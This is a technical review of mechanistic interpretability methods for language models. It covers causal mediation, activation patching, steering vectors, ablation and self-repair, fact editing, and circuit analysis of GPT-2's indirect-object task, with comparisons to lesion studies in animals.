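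In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this framework to language models, with a neuron or attention head in place of the aspirin. They studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1.

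Let y(man, nurse) be the ratio when the prompt says "man" but the chosen unit has the activation it would have had for "nurse". The three effects are then:

- Total effect = y(man, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1
- Direct effect = y(man, nurse) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1
- Indirect effect = y(nurse, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

The total effect in this example is about 92.6. If "man" is the clean prompt, researchers measure the indirect effect by patching clean activity into the corrupted run. The direct effect is what remains when they patch corrupted activity into the clean run.

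The invented example with "are" and "is" shows why the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Measured as differences instead of ratios, the total effect is 4.0, the indirect effect through the first head is 3.0, and the direct effect is 2.6 + 1.0 = 3.6. The indirect and direct effects sum to 6.6 because either head can produce most of the total effect.

Vig and colleagues found less of this overlap in GPT-2. On sentences that test how a model interprets pronouns, the summed effects of individual heads differed from their joint effect by at most 11.3%. In the smallest standard version, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. Many of the other 134 heads still mattered, because they reduced the effect. They also ran a network with random weights as a null model. Its total effect on sentences about occupations was 0.12, against about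 112 for the trained network, so the bias came from training.

An interpretability researcher can run the same network on two prompts, whereas a medical researcher can never observe the same patient at the same moment with and without a drug. The interpretability researcher can also create combinations of activity that no ordinary input would produce.

### How the corruption and the metric change the result

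*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) tested how much patching results depend on the researcher's choices. It compared two ways of corrupting a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". One replaces the landmark with a similar one, such as the Colosseum, and the other adds random noise to the landmark's embeddings, as an influential study of how models recall facts had done.

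In GPT-2 XL, adding noise produced a clear peak in the effect of patching the early-middle MLP layers. This peak was two to five times as high as the one produced by replacing words, which was barely visible.

A different task suggests why. The model should complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Some attention heads, called name movers, copy a name to the output. On normal prompts, they gave "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads attended to "John" in the same way. With noise instead, the heads split their attention, giving 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". Restoring the earlier heads that guide the name movers gave a patching score of 1.04 with replaced words but 0.49 with noise. The noise seems to have disrupted the mechanism as well as removed information.

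The results also depend on which words the researcher replaces. Replacing the second "John" revealed only one of the three main name movers, while replacing the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three with almost every combination of corruption method and metric.

The choice of metric can also hide units. Two heads in this model work against the right answer. In the corrupted run, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so patching could lower that average by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average effect, which required a fall of 0.027. One of the two heads lowered the probability by only 0.022, so they missed it with this metric but detected it with the logit difference.

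Changes in probability also exaggerate effects when the probability is near 50%. With two possible answers, a unit that raises the logit difference from 0 to 2 raises the right answer's probability from 50% to 88%. If the unit adds the same amount when the difference is already 4, the probability rises only from 98.2% to 99.8%.

Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words and measuring logit differences. Heimersheim and Nanda agree, but warn that a logit difference can improve when a patch merely damages the model. In the invented example, a patch that made the logits for "are" and "is" equal would move the difference from −1.0 to 0 and score 0.25, even though it restored no information about the subject. Checking each logit separately helps expose such cases.

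They also advise researchers to use several metrics and to test large parts of the network before smaller ones. Prompts that differ in only one narrow respect are best for finding out what a unit tracks. To confirm a proposed mechanism, researchers should use more varied prompts, corrupt everything outside the mechanism, and check that the behaviour persists.

### Adding a vector

Patching replaces some of the model's activity with activity it produced on another input. Steering adds a vector that the researcher chooses, which can shift the activity further than any ordinary input would. Steering tests whether a change along some direction can produce a given behaviour.

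The simplest steering vector is the difference between averages that also serves as a simple probe. To steer a model towards baseball, a researcher computes it from texts that mention baseball and texts that do not:

v = average activation with baseball − average activation without it

If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), their difference v is (2, 0). The second coordinate cancels because it is the same in both averages. If every baseball text were also informal, v would contain informality too. The researcher usually scales v to length 1, then replaces h with h + αv at each token as the model writes, where α sets the strength.

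*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with other ways of controlling a model, using 500 concepts and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. A language model gave each response three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any one gave a zero overall. The researchers also tested how well most of the methods detected the concepts in text.

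| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, which trains a small edit to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

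Full fine-tuning scored 0.676, but the researchers tested it only on the smaller model and 20 concepts. Prompting did best, and its lead was wider in the larger model. Increasing α made every steering method worse at following instructions.

The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst at steering, probably because the best direction for detecting a concept may be a poor one for steering. This problem is also familiar from brain imaging. Suppose one coordinate contains the concept plus some noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best detector subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept changes only the first coordinate, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). Adding the detector's direction would also change the second coordinate, with unintended effects.

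In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the poor result for autoencoders came partly from bad labels. They matched features to the tags users had given posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites and kept up to 50 of the best matches per site. On several sites, steering the 9-billion-parameter model with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but below prompting.

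This comparison is imperfect because the tags were simpler than the original labels, and prompting improved with them too. The features were also the best matches from a large dictionary, so the result is weak evidence about a typical feature. But most of the gap between steering and prompting in how well responses included the concept disappeared, and simpler labels alone would not explain that.

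Jørgensen and Hansen also filtered features by a measure of their effect on the output. Leaving out this filter made only a modest difference, so features selected by correlation alone often had the effects their labels suggested. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage, less useful than prompting in a product but valuable for testing whether a label is right.

### Electrical stimulation and injected concepts

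Neuroscientists have long used electrodes to add activity to brains. Stimulating face-selective sites in a monkey's brain, for example, makes the monkey more likely to judge that a noisy picture shows a face. Like the other face-cell experiments that Hu and colleagues discuss, this one does not show what the cells compute. Using a steering vector to make a model write about baseball has the same limit.

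Steering is much more precise than electrical stimulation. Current from an electrode excites nearby cells regardless of what they respond to, as well as fibres that are only passing through. Optogenetics can be more selective, because it targets cells that researchers have genetically modified to respond to light. A steering vector can change each of thousands of neurons by a different amount, and the researcher can rerun the same input without it. But steering and electrical stimulation can both push a system into states that it never enters by itself, so a strong effect may be a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour.

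People can also report what they notice during stimulation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first released in 2025, tested for a similar ability in language models. Lindsey added a vector for a known concept to a model's activations and checked whether the model's reports about its own state reflected the change. According to Transformer's news article on the study, *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injected concept in about 20% of trials, and weaker models did much worse.

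A model that correctly names the injected concept might only show that steering works. If a vector for "ocean" makes the model more likely to write "ocean", it will also do so when someone asks about an injected thought. Whether the model first reports that something is there is therefore more interesting. There is no obvious reason for a vector for "ocean" to make "yes" more likely than "no", unless it makes the model agree with questions in general. Ruling that out requires trials with no injection.

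In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the prompt tells the model that it is talking to an interpretability researcher, then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and what the thought is about. The paper grades separately whether the model claims to have noticed a thought and whether it also names the right concept or a closely related one. A model that denies noticing anything but then mentions the concept fails both.

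VentureBeat reported that Lindsey called the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". Models also often added details about their experience that the researchers could not verify. Because researchers know what they injected, they can compare it with the model's report. A correct report is evidence that the injected activity can influence what the model says about itself. It is much weaker evidence that the model can report states that arise without an injection, as in ordinary conversation, where researchers have no known state to compare with the report.

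## When do interventions give the wrong answer?

Intervening on a unit can mislead in two ways. The output may hardly change even though the network relies on the unit, or it may change a lot even though the unit does not do what the result suggests.

The first error can occur when units are redundant. Suppose two units, A and B, carry the same signal, and the network's output is the larger of the two. When the signal is 3, setting either unit to zero leaves the output at 3, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. A researcher who removed one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this redundancy overdetermination, meaning that several pathways are each sufficient for the behaviour.

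Brains contain similar arrangements. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion methods in animals, describes two structures that can each trigger rapid eye movements: the frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain. Destroying either one impairs these movements only for a while, but destroying both causes a lasting impairment.

### Compensation in language models

Removing part of a language model often does less harm than the part's own contribution would suggest. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance by its direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. They also measured it by how far that logit fell when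 they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt.

They expected the second number to be at least as large as the first, because ablating a layer also removes its input to later layers. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. In their examples, removing one attention layer made a later one contribute more. Late MLP stages, which normally lower the logit of the preferred token, also lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. This model's developers had not used dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network and that researchers had suspected of causing such backups.

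Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 logits and ablating it lowers the right token's logit by only 0.2, then

compensation = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

They found that, for many heads in the later layers of models of various sizes and families, later parts of the model compensated when the head was ablated, but only partially and erratically. For the same head, later parts might make up for none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another. So no fixed correction factor can convert an ablation result into the head's true importance.

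### How the masking works

Some of the compensation is a side effect of how the model rescales the residual stream. Before applying its last matrix, the model divides the stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. A head that pushes in the same direction as other parts makes the stream longer, so removing the head shrinks the divisor and amplifies everything else. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 and the head contributes 0.5. If removing the head increases the other contributions by 2%, they restore about 0.3 of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this rescaling accounts for up to 30% of compensation.

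Opposing units account for some of the rest. Suppose a late neuron subtracts 0.7 from a logit for every 1 that a head adds. Removing a head that adds 1 then lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the neuron's subtraction disappears too. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases studied. In another model, the neurons that compensated most varied from prompt to prompt.

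An ablation of A can thus mislead for at least three reasons, which a researcher can tell apart by also recording B:

| Arrangement | Intact network | After removing A |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant units (output is the larger) | A = 3, B = 3, output 3 | B = 3, output 3 |
| Backup that switches on (output is the sum) | A = 3, B = 0, output 3 | B = 3, output 3 |
| Opposing unit (output is the sum) | A = 3, B = −2, output 1 | B = 0, output 0 |

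### Does a backup switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that any unit needs to switch on after an ablation. A study that compares only the intact and the ablated network has two measurements, which are not enough to distinguish a unit that switches on from one that always responds in proportion to its input. Ahmad et al. therefore varied the strength of the intervention.

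Their four models had to say whether a statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers scaled the signal in these neurons by a number λ. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it is halfway between its values for the true and the false version of a statement, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite version. Between −1 and 1, the contributions of most later units to the verdict fell close to a straight line:

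contribution = c + γλ

A unit with c = 1 and γ = −2 contributes −1 in the intact model, +1 when λ is 0, and +3 when λ is −1. Anyone who saw only the first and last values would think the unit had become active as a backup, although it followed the same rule throughout. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that compensation is the release of existing opposition.

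The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch in these units. It is unclear how common such units are, because the researchers chose units whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. They also ran a smaller test on GPT-2, using the earlier task in which the model has to end a sentence with the correct one of two names. Seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

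Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in ordinary runs, layers in five of seven model families tend to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The next layer opposed a contribution more strongly when they doubled it, and could even push in the direction of the missing contribution when they removed it. But GPT-2, one of the two families without this pattern between neighbouring layers, also compensates, so the pattern cannot fully explain compensation.

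Compensation may also depend on model size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the same kind of name task in six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. They compared ablations that removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution from the heads that retrieve the right name. The rest of the network made up for the whole loss in the smallest model, which has 410 million parameters, but about 0.38 logits were not recovered in the largest, which has 12 billion.

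One reason is that the smallest model had more suppression to lift, since its suppressing heads normally reduced the right name's lead by about 1.1 logits, against 0.2 in the largest. The trend also appeared in a second model family, but on the same task. McGrath and colleagues found much stronger compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model when they removed whole layers on factual prompts, so size is not the only factor. Still, an ablation may not mean the same thing in a small model as in a large one.

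### Finding the backups

Removing units together is the obvious remedy, but a model with 144 heads has over 10,000 pairs of them and nearly half a million triples. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids testing every combination. It starts with heads already known to matter and measures the effect of ablating each remaining head twice, once with the known heads in place and once without them. It then ranks the remaining heads by how much their effect grows when the known heads are removed. In the invented example, removing B has an effect of 0 when A is present and 3 when A is gone, so B's score is high, and a unit that never matters scores 0.

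They tested the method on GPT-2 small. In the name task, removing the three main name mover heads changed the correct name's original lead of 2.57 logits by only 0.28. Earlier researchers had identified eight backup heads. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one separately.

The method ranked the eight backups above other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed sets of three other heads, which did similar damage, the score dropped to about 0.40, so the method detected backups for particular heads rather than a general response to damage. When they removed the name movers but held the heads the method had found at their original outputs, the right name's lead fell sharply, which shows that the change in those heads had been preserving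 it.

The method still needs a good starting set of heads. If a researcher has missed both A and B, testing each against an unrelated head will not reveal either.

### Sudden silencing and slow recovery

The zebra finch experiments mentioned earlier show the opposite error, in which a region seems to do more than it does. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, studied Nif, a small region that sends excitatory signals to HVC, which is thought to set the timing of the song. When they silenced Nif with a drug, the birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were as disordered as the babbling of young birds, as if Nif helped to produce the song. Yet birds whose Nif the researchers had destroyed sang much as before when they started again two days later. They had not sung in between, so they could not have relearned the song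 through practice.

To see what happened in those two days, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. Activity in HVC dropped immediately, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. The song was reliably back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity pattern by about the third. The researchers propose that HVC can produce the song itself but needs a certain amount of excitation. When input from Nif suddenly stops, many HVC neurons cannot reach their firing threshold until they adjust their sensitivity. A computer simulation of this process reproduced the slower and prematurely ended songs seen after the lesions, though the researchers do not rule out other mechanisms.

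They found the same discrepancy in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex ruined the rats' performance, but rats that had lost their motor cortex could still do the task 5 to 10 days later. One rat went through both procedures, with the same results.

Otchy and colleagues call a region permissive if a behaviour requires the region to be active at the time but the region supplies no essential information. An instructive region supplies the behaviour with information or computation that isn't available elsewhere. Suddenly silencing either kind of region disrupts the behaviour.

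Artificial networks have permissive units too. The hypothetical unit in the previous section output 10 after plural subjects and 8 after singular ones. Its steady output of about 9 is permissive, and the difference between the two values is instructive. Zero ablation removes both the steady output and the difference, so it resembles the sudden silencing of Nif.

The analogy is weaker for recovery. A model's weights stay fixed during an ablation experiment, so the model can't adjust over several days as HVC did. Every ablation is therefore a sudden silencing, and the closest equivalent to a permanent lesion would be training the model further without the unit.

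When a behaviour recovers after an intervention, the original mechanism may not have recovered. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in songbirds' HVC. The birds sang badly for one to three months and then recovered a song very like the original, but some HVC activity remained abnormal.

### Silencing one side or both

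Combining interventions can also show how parts depend on each other. The mouse experiment mentioned earlier, from *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* (Li, Daie and colleagues, 2016), investigated how a motor area keeps a plan active until the animal moves. As Hu and colleagues explain, each side of the brain might sustain the plan through its own connections, both sides might hold it redundantly, or each might depend on the other.

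The quick recovery after one-sided silencing counts against the idea that each side needs the other to keep the plan. But it does not show whether the silenced side recovered by itself or received the plan from the other side or a third region. The other side is the most likely source, because the two sides did not recover in time when both were silenced.

A researcher can use the same design in a language model by ablating two heads separately and then together, recording the intermediate activations and the output each time. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects, each head can compensate for the loss of the other. If one ablation does all the damage and the other adds nothing, the heads may be successive steps in one pathway.

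### Activations outside the normal range

An ablation may also put the network in a state that no input could produce. The network was not trained on such states, so its response may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair in models was purposeful, but came to suspect that many cases might be side effects of these states.

The scale that Ahmad and colleagues use shows how unnatural an ablation can be. If the researcher sets a unit to the value v, then

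λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the unit's values on the two versions of a prompt, and Δ is its value on the other version minus its value on the current one. The invented unit has values of 10 and 8, so m is 9, and Δ is −2 on a plural sentence. Zero ablation gives λ = 18/(−2) = −9, while replacing the unit's value with its singular value gives λ = −1. Zero ablation therefore puts the unit nine times as far from the midpoint as the replacement does. Mean ablation gives λ = 0, and resampling gives λ = 1 or −1.

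A real unit's values vary from one pair of prompts to the next, so the same method applies a different dose each time. The dose is very large when the two values in a pair are close together. Two studies that both report the effect of "ablating" a unit may have changed it in quite different ways.

Zero ablation also tends to disturb the final rescaling more than resampling or mean ablation does. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in the small model Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most. Resampling reduced the rescaling's divisor on 91% of these tokens, mean ablation on 99% and zero ablation on all of them. In another head, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, holding the rescaling fixed, or patching a single path instead of the whole unit. Testing several intervention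 strengths, as Ahmad and colleagues did, would also show whether a result holds only far outside the normal range.

Steering often goes well beyond that range, as it did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering may need to be this strong because the next layer cancels part of what the researcher adds. They did not test this explanation directly, but they found that the cancellation began to weaken once they more than doubled a layer's contribution.

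### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

The place where an intervention locates a piece of knowledge might also be the best place to edit it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using a form of activation patching called causal tracing. The corrupted run uses the same prompt as the clean one, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", but adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" so that the model no longer favours "Seattle". The researcher then restores the clean activation at one position and layer at a time and measures how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

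Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers at the subject's last token had a particularly strong effect. Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs store facts about the subject. To test this, they changed the weights of one MLP so that the model would, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edits generally carried over to rephrased prompts and left other facts unchanged, and Meng and colleagues took this as support for their conclusion.

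In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested, fact by fact, whether edits work best in the layers where tracing finds the largest effects, as they should if tracing shows where a fact is stored. They found almost no relationship. The choice of layer predicted an edit's success far better than the tracing result for that fact did. Tracing helped predict success a little in a version of the task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to restore the right answer despite the noise, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

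The residual stream helps explain this result. Suppose layer 15 normally adds 4 to the logit of "Seattle". Changing layer 8 or layer 20 so that it adds 10 to the logit of "Paris" would change the answer, although neither layer stored the original fact. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing may reveal where a model carries information, but they consider where to change its weights a different question. Their result does not refute the claim that middle layers store facts, but it means that successful editing is not strong evidence for that claim.

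Later work has weakened both tracing and editing as evidence of location. Zhang and Nanda's comparison, described in the previous section, found that the strong peak in the middle layers depended heavily on adding noise to the landmark's name instead of replacing it. Wang and Veitch's *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) gave an example in which the best edits at randomly chosen locations worked as well as retraining the whole model.

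How researchers find the parts of a model to edit may still matter. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared edits to parts chosen for their effect on the output with edits to parts that look up facts about a subject. Edits to the lookup parts held up better when the format of the question changed, and the old knowledge was harder to restore with further training. An account of what a part does therefore seems a better guide to editing than the size of its effect.

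### Directions that wake a dormant pathway

Patching can give a false positive even when the patched model behaves exactly as predicted. This can happen when a researcher patches only a direction v of length 1, which means replacing the activation h with

h + ((h′ − h)·v)v

where h′ is the activation on the other input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed the problem with a tiny network in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* It has one input x and three hidden units:

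h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, and the signal reaches it only through h₃. Suppose x is 1, so that h = (1, 0, 1). We patch along the direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), which leaves out h₃, using a run where x was −1 and h′ = (−1, 0, −1). The patch subtracts 1 from each of the first two units and gives (0, −1, 1). The output is now −2 + 1 = −1, the same as if x had been −1.

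h₁ contains the signal but does not affect the output, and h₂ affects the output but never contains the signal. Patching along v, which combines the two, copies the signal from h₁ into h₂ and activates a pathway that is dormant in normal use. A researcher who saw the effect would wrongly conclude that the network represents x along v. Methods that train a direction to have the largest possible patching effect could easily find such a combination.

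Makelov and colleagues also reported this illusion in language models, in the name task and in factual recall. They connected it to the kind of weight edit that Meng and colleagues used. An edit that works through a dormant pathway could succeed in a layer that contributes little to recalling the fact, which would help explain the findings of Hase and colleagues.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They showed that some reasonable explanations also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and they attributed the illusions found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. In October 2026 Ahmad and colleagues still described the claim as contested.

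The reply makes it harder to say how often the problem occurs in practice, and it means a direction isn't necessarily wrong if part of it has no effect on the output. But the three-unit example shows that a perfect patching result doesn't prove that a direction is right. A researcher can test a direction by dropping the part that cannot affect the output. In the example this leaves only h₂, which is 0 in both runs, so the patch does nothing. If the direction had been h₃ alone, the patch would have worked without h₁ or h₂. The researcher can also compare the patched activations with normal ones, in which h₂ is never −1.

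## How are separate findings joined into a circuit and tested?

Ablation and patching usually give results about one unit or one path at a time. To explain a behaviour, researchers combine many such results into a circuit, a set of units and connections that together carry out the behaviour. The work usually has five steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that call for it, and a metric such as the difference between two logits.
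2. Find the units that directly affect the metric.
3. Trace the paths into those units from earlier ones, and continue back to the input.
4. Work out what operation each unit performs.
5. Remove everything outside the circuit and check that the behaviour survives.

### The name task in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, did this for the name task from earlier sections. In one prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and it was higher on 99.3% of prompts.

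A simple algorithm solves the task by listing the names so far, crossing out any that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this algorithm.

They found the heads by working backwards from the output. They took one head at a time and patched its direct path to the logits, using its activation from a similar prompt with three unrelated names. Patching three late heads lowered the right name's lead sharply. The researchers then patched the paths into those three heads to see which earlier heads they depended on, and repeated this until they reached heads that work directly on the repeated name. On the example sentence, the main kinds of head do the following, roughly from early layers to late ones:

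| Kind of head | Position where it works | Where it attends | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went" | First "John" | That "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | Second "John" | First "John" | Where "John" appeared before |
| Induction | Second "John" | "went" | Also where "John" appeared before |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | "to" | Second "John" | Which position and name to avoid |
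| Name mover | "to" | "Mary" | The name it attends to |

The circuit also includes the two heads that work against the right answer and the eight backups for the name movers.

Wang and colleagues tested several of these roles separately. To check that name movers copy names, they calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name had one of the five highest logits over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. When they patched the paths from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

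They also tested what information travels along these paths by patching the duplicate token and induction heads with activations from sentences that signalled a different position for the first "John". This did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position did less than 8% as much. These early heads therefore mostly pass on the repeated name's position rather than the name itself, a distinction that an ablation could not have revealed.

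The account leaves out the MLP stages. The model could still do the task when any one MLP stage after the first was removed, but not when all of them were. The researchers did not work out what these stages contribute.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also defined three tests for a circuit as a whole. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference when mean ablation removes everything outside C. They took the means from prompts with three different names, because means from the task's own prompts would have preserved the information that one name is repeated, which is part of what the circuit has to detect.

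Faithfulness requires the circuit to do the task about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, where F is the average logit difference, M is the model and C is the circuit. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's average logit difference. Because F is an average, a circuit could get a perfect score even if its logit difference were 2 above the model's on half of the prompts and 2 below it on the rest.

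Completeness requires the circuit C and the full model M to perform similarly when the same units are removed from both. For every set K of units in the circuit, the performance gap |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small.

Minimality requires every unit in the circuit to matter in at least one situation. For each unit v, there should be some set K of other units in the circuit such that removing v makes a large difference once K has been removed.

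The network from the previous section, whose output is the larger of two identical signals A and B, shows why faithfulness is not enough. Suppose both signals are 3, and the network also contains a unit D that does nothing.

| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, both outputs are 3 | No: without A, the circuit gives 0 and the network 3 | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes: once B is gone, removing A lowers the output from 3 to 0 |
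| A, B and D | Yes | Yes | No: removing D never changes anything |

In GPT-2 small, every head passed the minimality test, though some accounted for little more than 1% of the original logit difference. Completeness was harder to test, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The gap was small for random subsets and for subsets containing every head of one kind. But when the researchers built subsets one step at a time to make the gap as large as possible, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The model therefore has ways of doing the task that the circuit does not contain.

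They also tried a smaller circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's logit. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, so by faithfulness alone it looked at least as good as the full circuit. But it failed the completeness test much more easily, even on random subsets.

Later researchers often use a simpler version of completeness. Arora and colleagues, for example, remove the whole circuit at once and measure what fraction of the behaviour remains, so a perfect circuit scores 0. This amounts to testing a single K, the entire circuit. This test would reveal the missing B in the example, but it could miss the kind of failure that Wang and colleagues found by searching.

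### New prompts and other models

An explanation should also predict what happens on new prompts. Wang and colleagues wrote prompts that repeat both names, by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives her something. Crossing out repeated names leaves no name to choose on these prompts, so the model should make more errors. It preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of them, compared with 0.7% of ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The explanation correctly predicted the increase in errors, but its success is partial because the model was still right more than three quarters of the time, and the simple algorithm does not explain how.

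A circuit found in one model may not exist in others. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the hope that similar features and circuits recur across tasks and models, called the universality hypothesis. Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium. There too, only a few heads directly affected the answer, but some of them did not attend to either name, so the mechanism seemed more complicated.

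*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reviews later tests of circuit analyses. Tigges and colleagues found that many of these analyses hold up across training and model size, but Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores can change a lot with seemingly minor changes in how the researcher ablates the rest of the model. A score of 87% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the ablation was done.

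The circuit is now so well known that rediscovering it is weak evidence of an AI agent's research ability. In an answer reproduced in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 lists the main types of head but wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic. It also says the S-inhibition heads directly suppress the wrong name's logit, when they mainly redirect the name movers' attention. Removing these heads would worsen the model's answer under either description, so ablation alone would not reveal the mistake.

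### How an attribution graph works

According to Ameisen and colleagues, Conmy and others automated much of the search for circuits in 2023, but such methods find the important parts and connections without explaining what they do. Ameisen and colleagues therefore built circuits from learned features, which researchers can label before they study the connections. The result, an attribution graph, shows how features affect one another and the output on a single prompt.

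The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLP layers. Each of its features takes input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

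In an 18-layer research model, replacing all the MLP stages with the transcoder left the most likely next token unchanged on only half of the test prompts, after the researchers had left out prompts that were too easy. For each prompt they study, they therefore add back the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder misses, as an "error node" that nobody can interpret. They also fix the attention weights and the rescaling of the residual stream at their values on that prompt. The resulting model matches the original exactly on that prompt, but it may respond differently from the original when a researcher changes something.

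With these values fixed, everything between two features is linear. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) derives the effect of one feature on another for the simplest case, in which the signal travels only through the residual stream:

effect of s on t = aₛ(dₛ · eₜ)

Here aₛ is the activation of the earlier feature s, dₛ is the vector it adds to the stream, and eₜ is the vector that the later feature t uses to read from the stream. If attention heads carry the signal to another position, one first multiplies dₛ by their fixed weights and matrices.

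Suppose a "Texas" feature adds (0.5, 0) per unit of activation, and a "say Austin" feature reads with (2, 1). The dot product is 1, so a "Texas" activation of 3 contributes 3 to the input of "say Austin". Every feature's input is a sum of such contributions, so if a "capital" feature contributes another 1 and an error node contributes −0.5, the total input to "say Austin" is 3.5.

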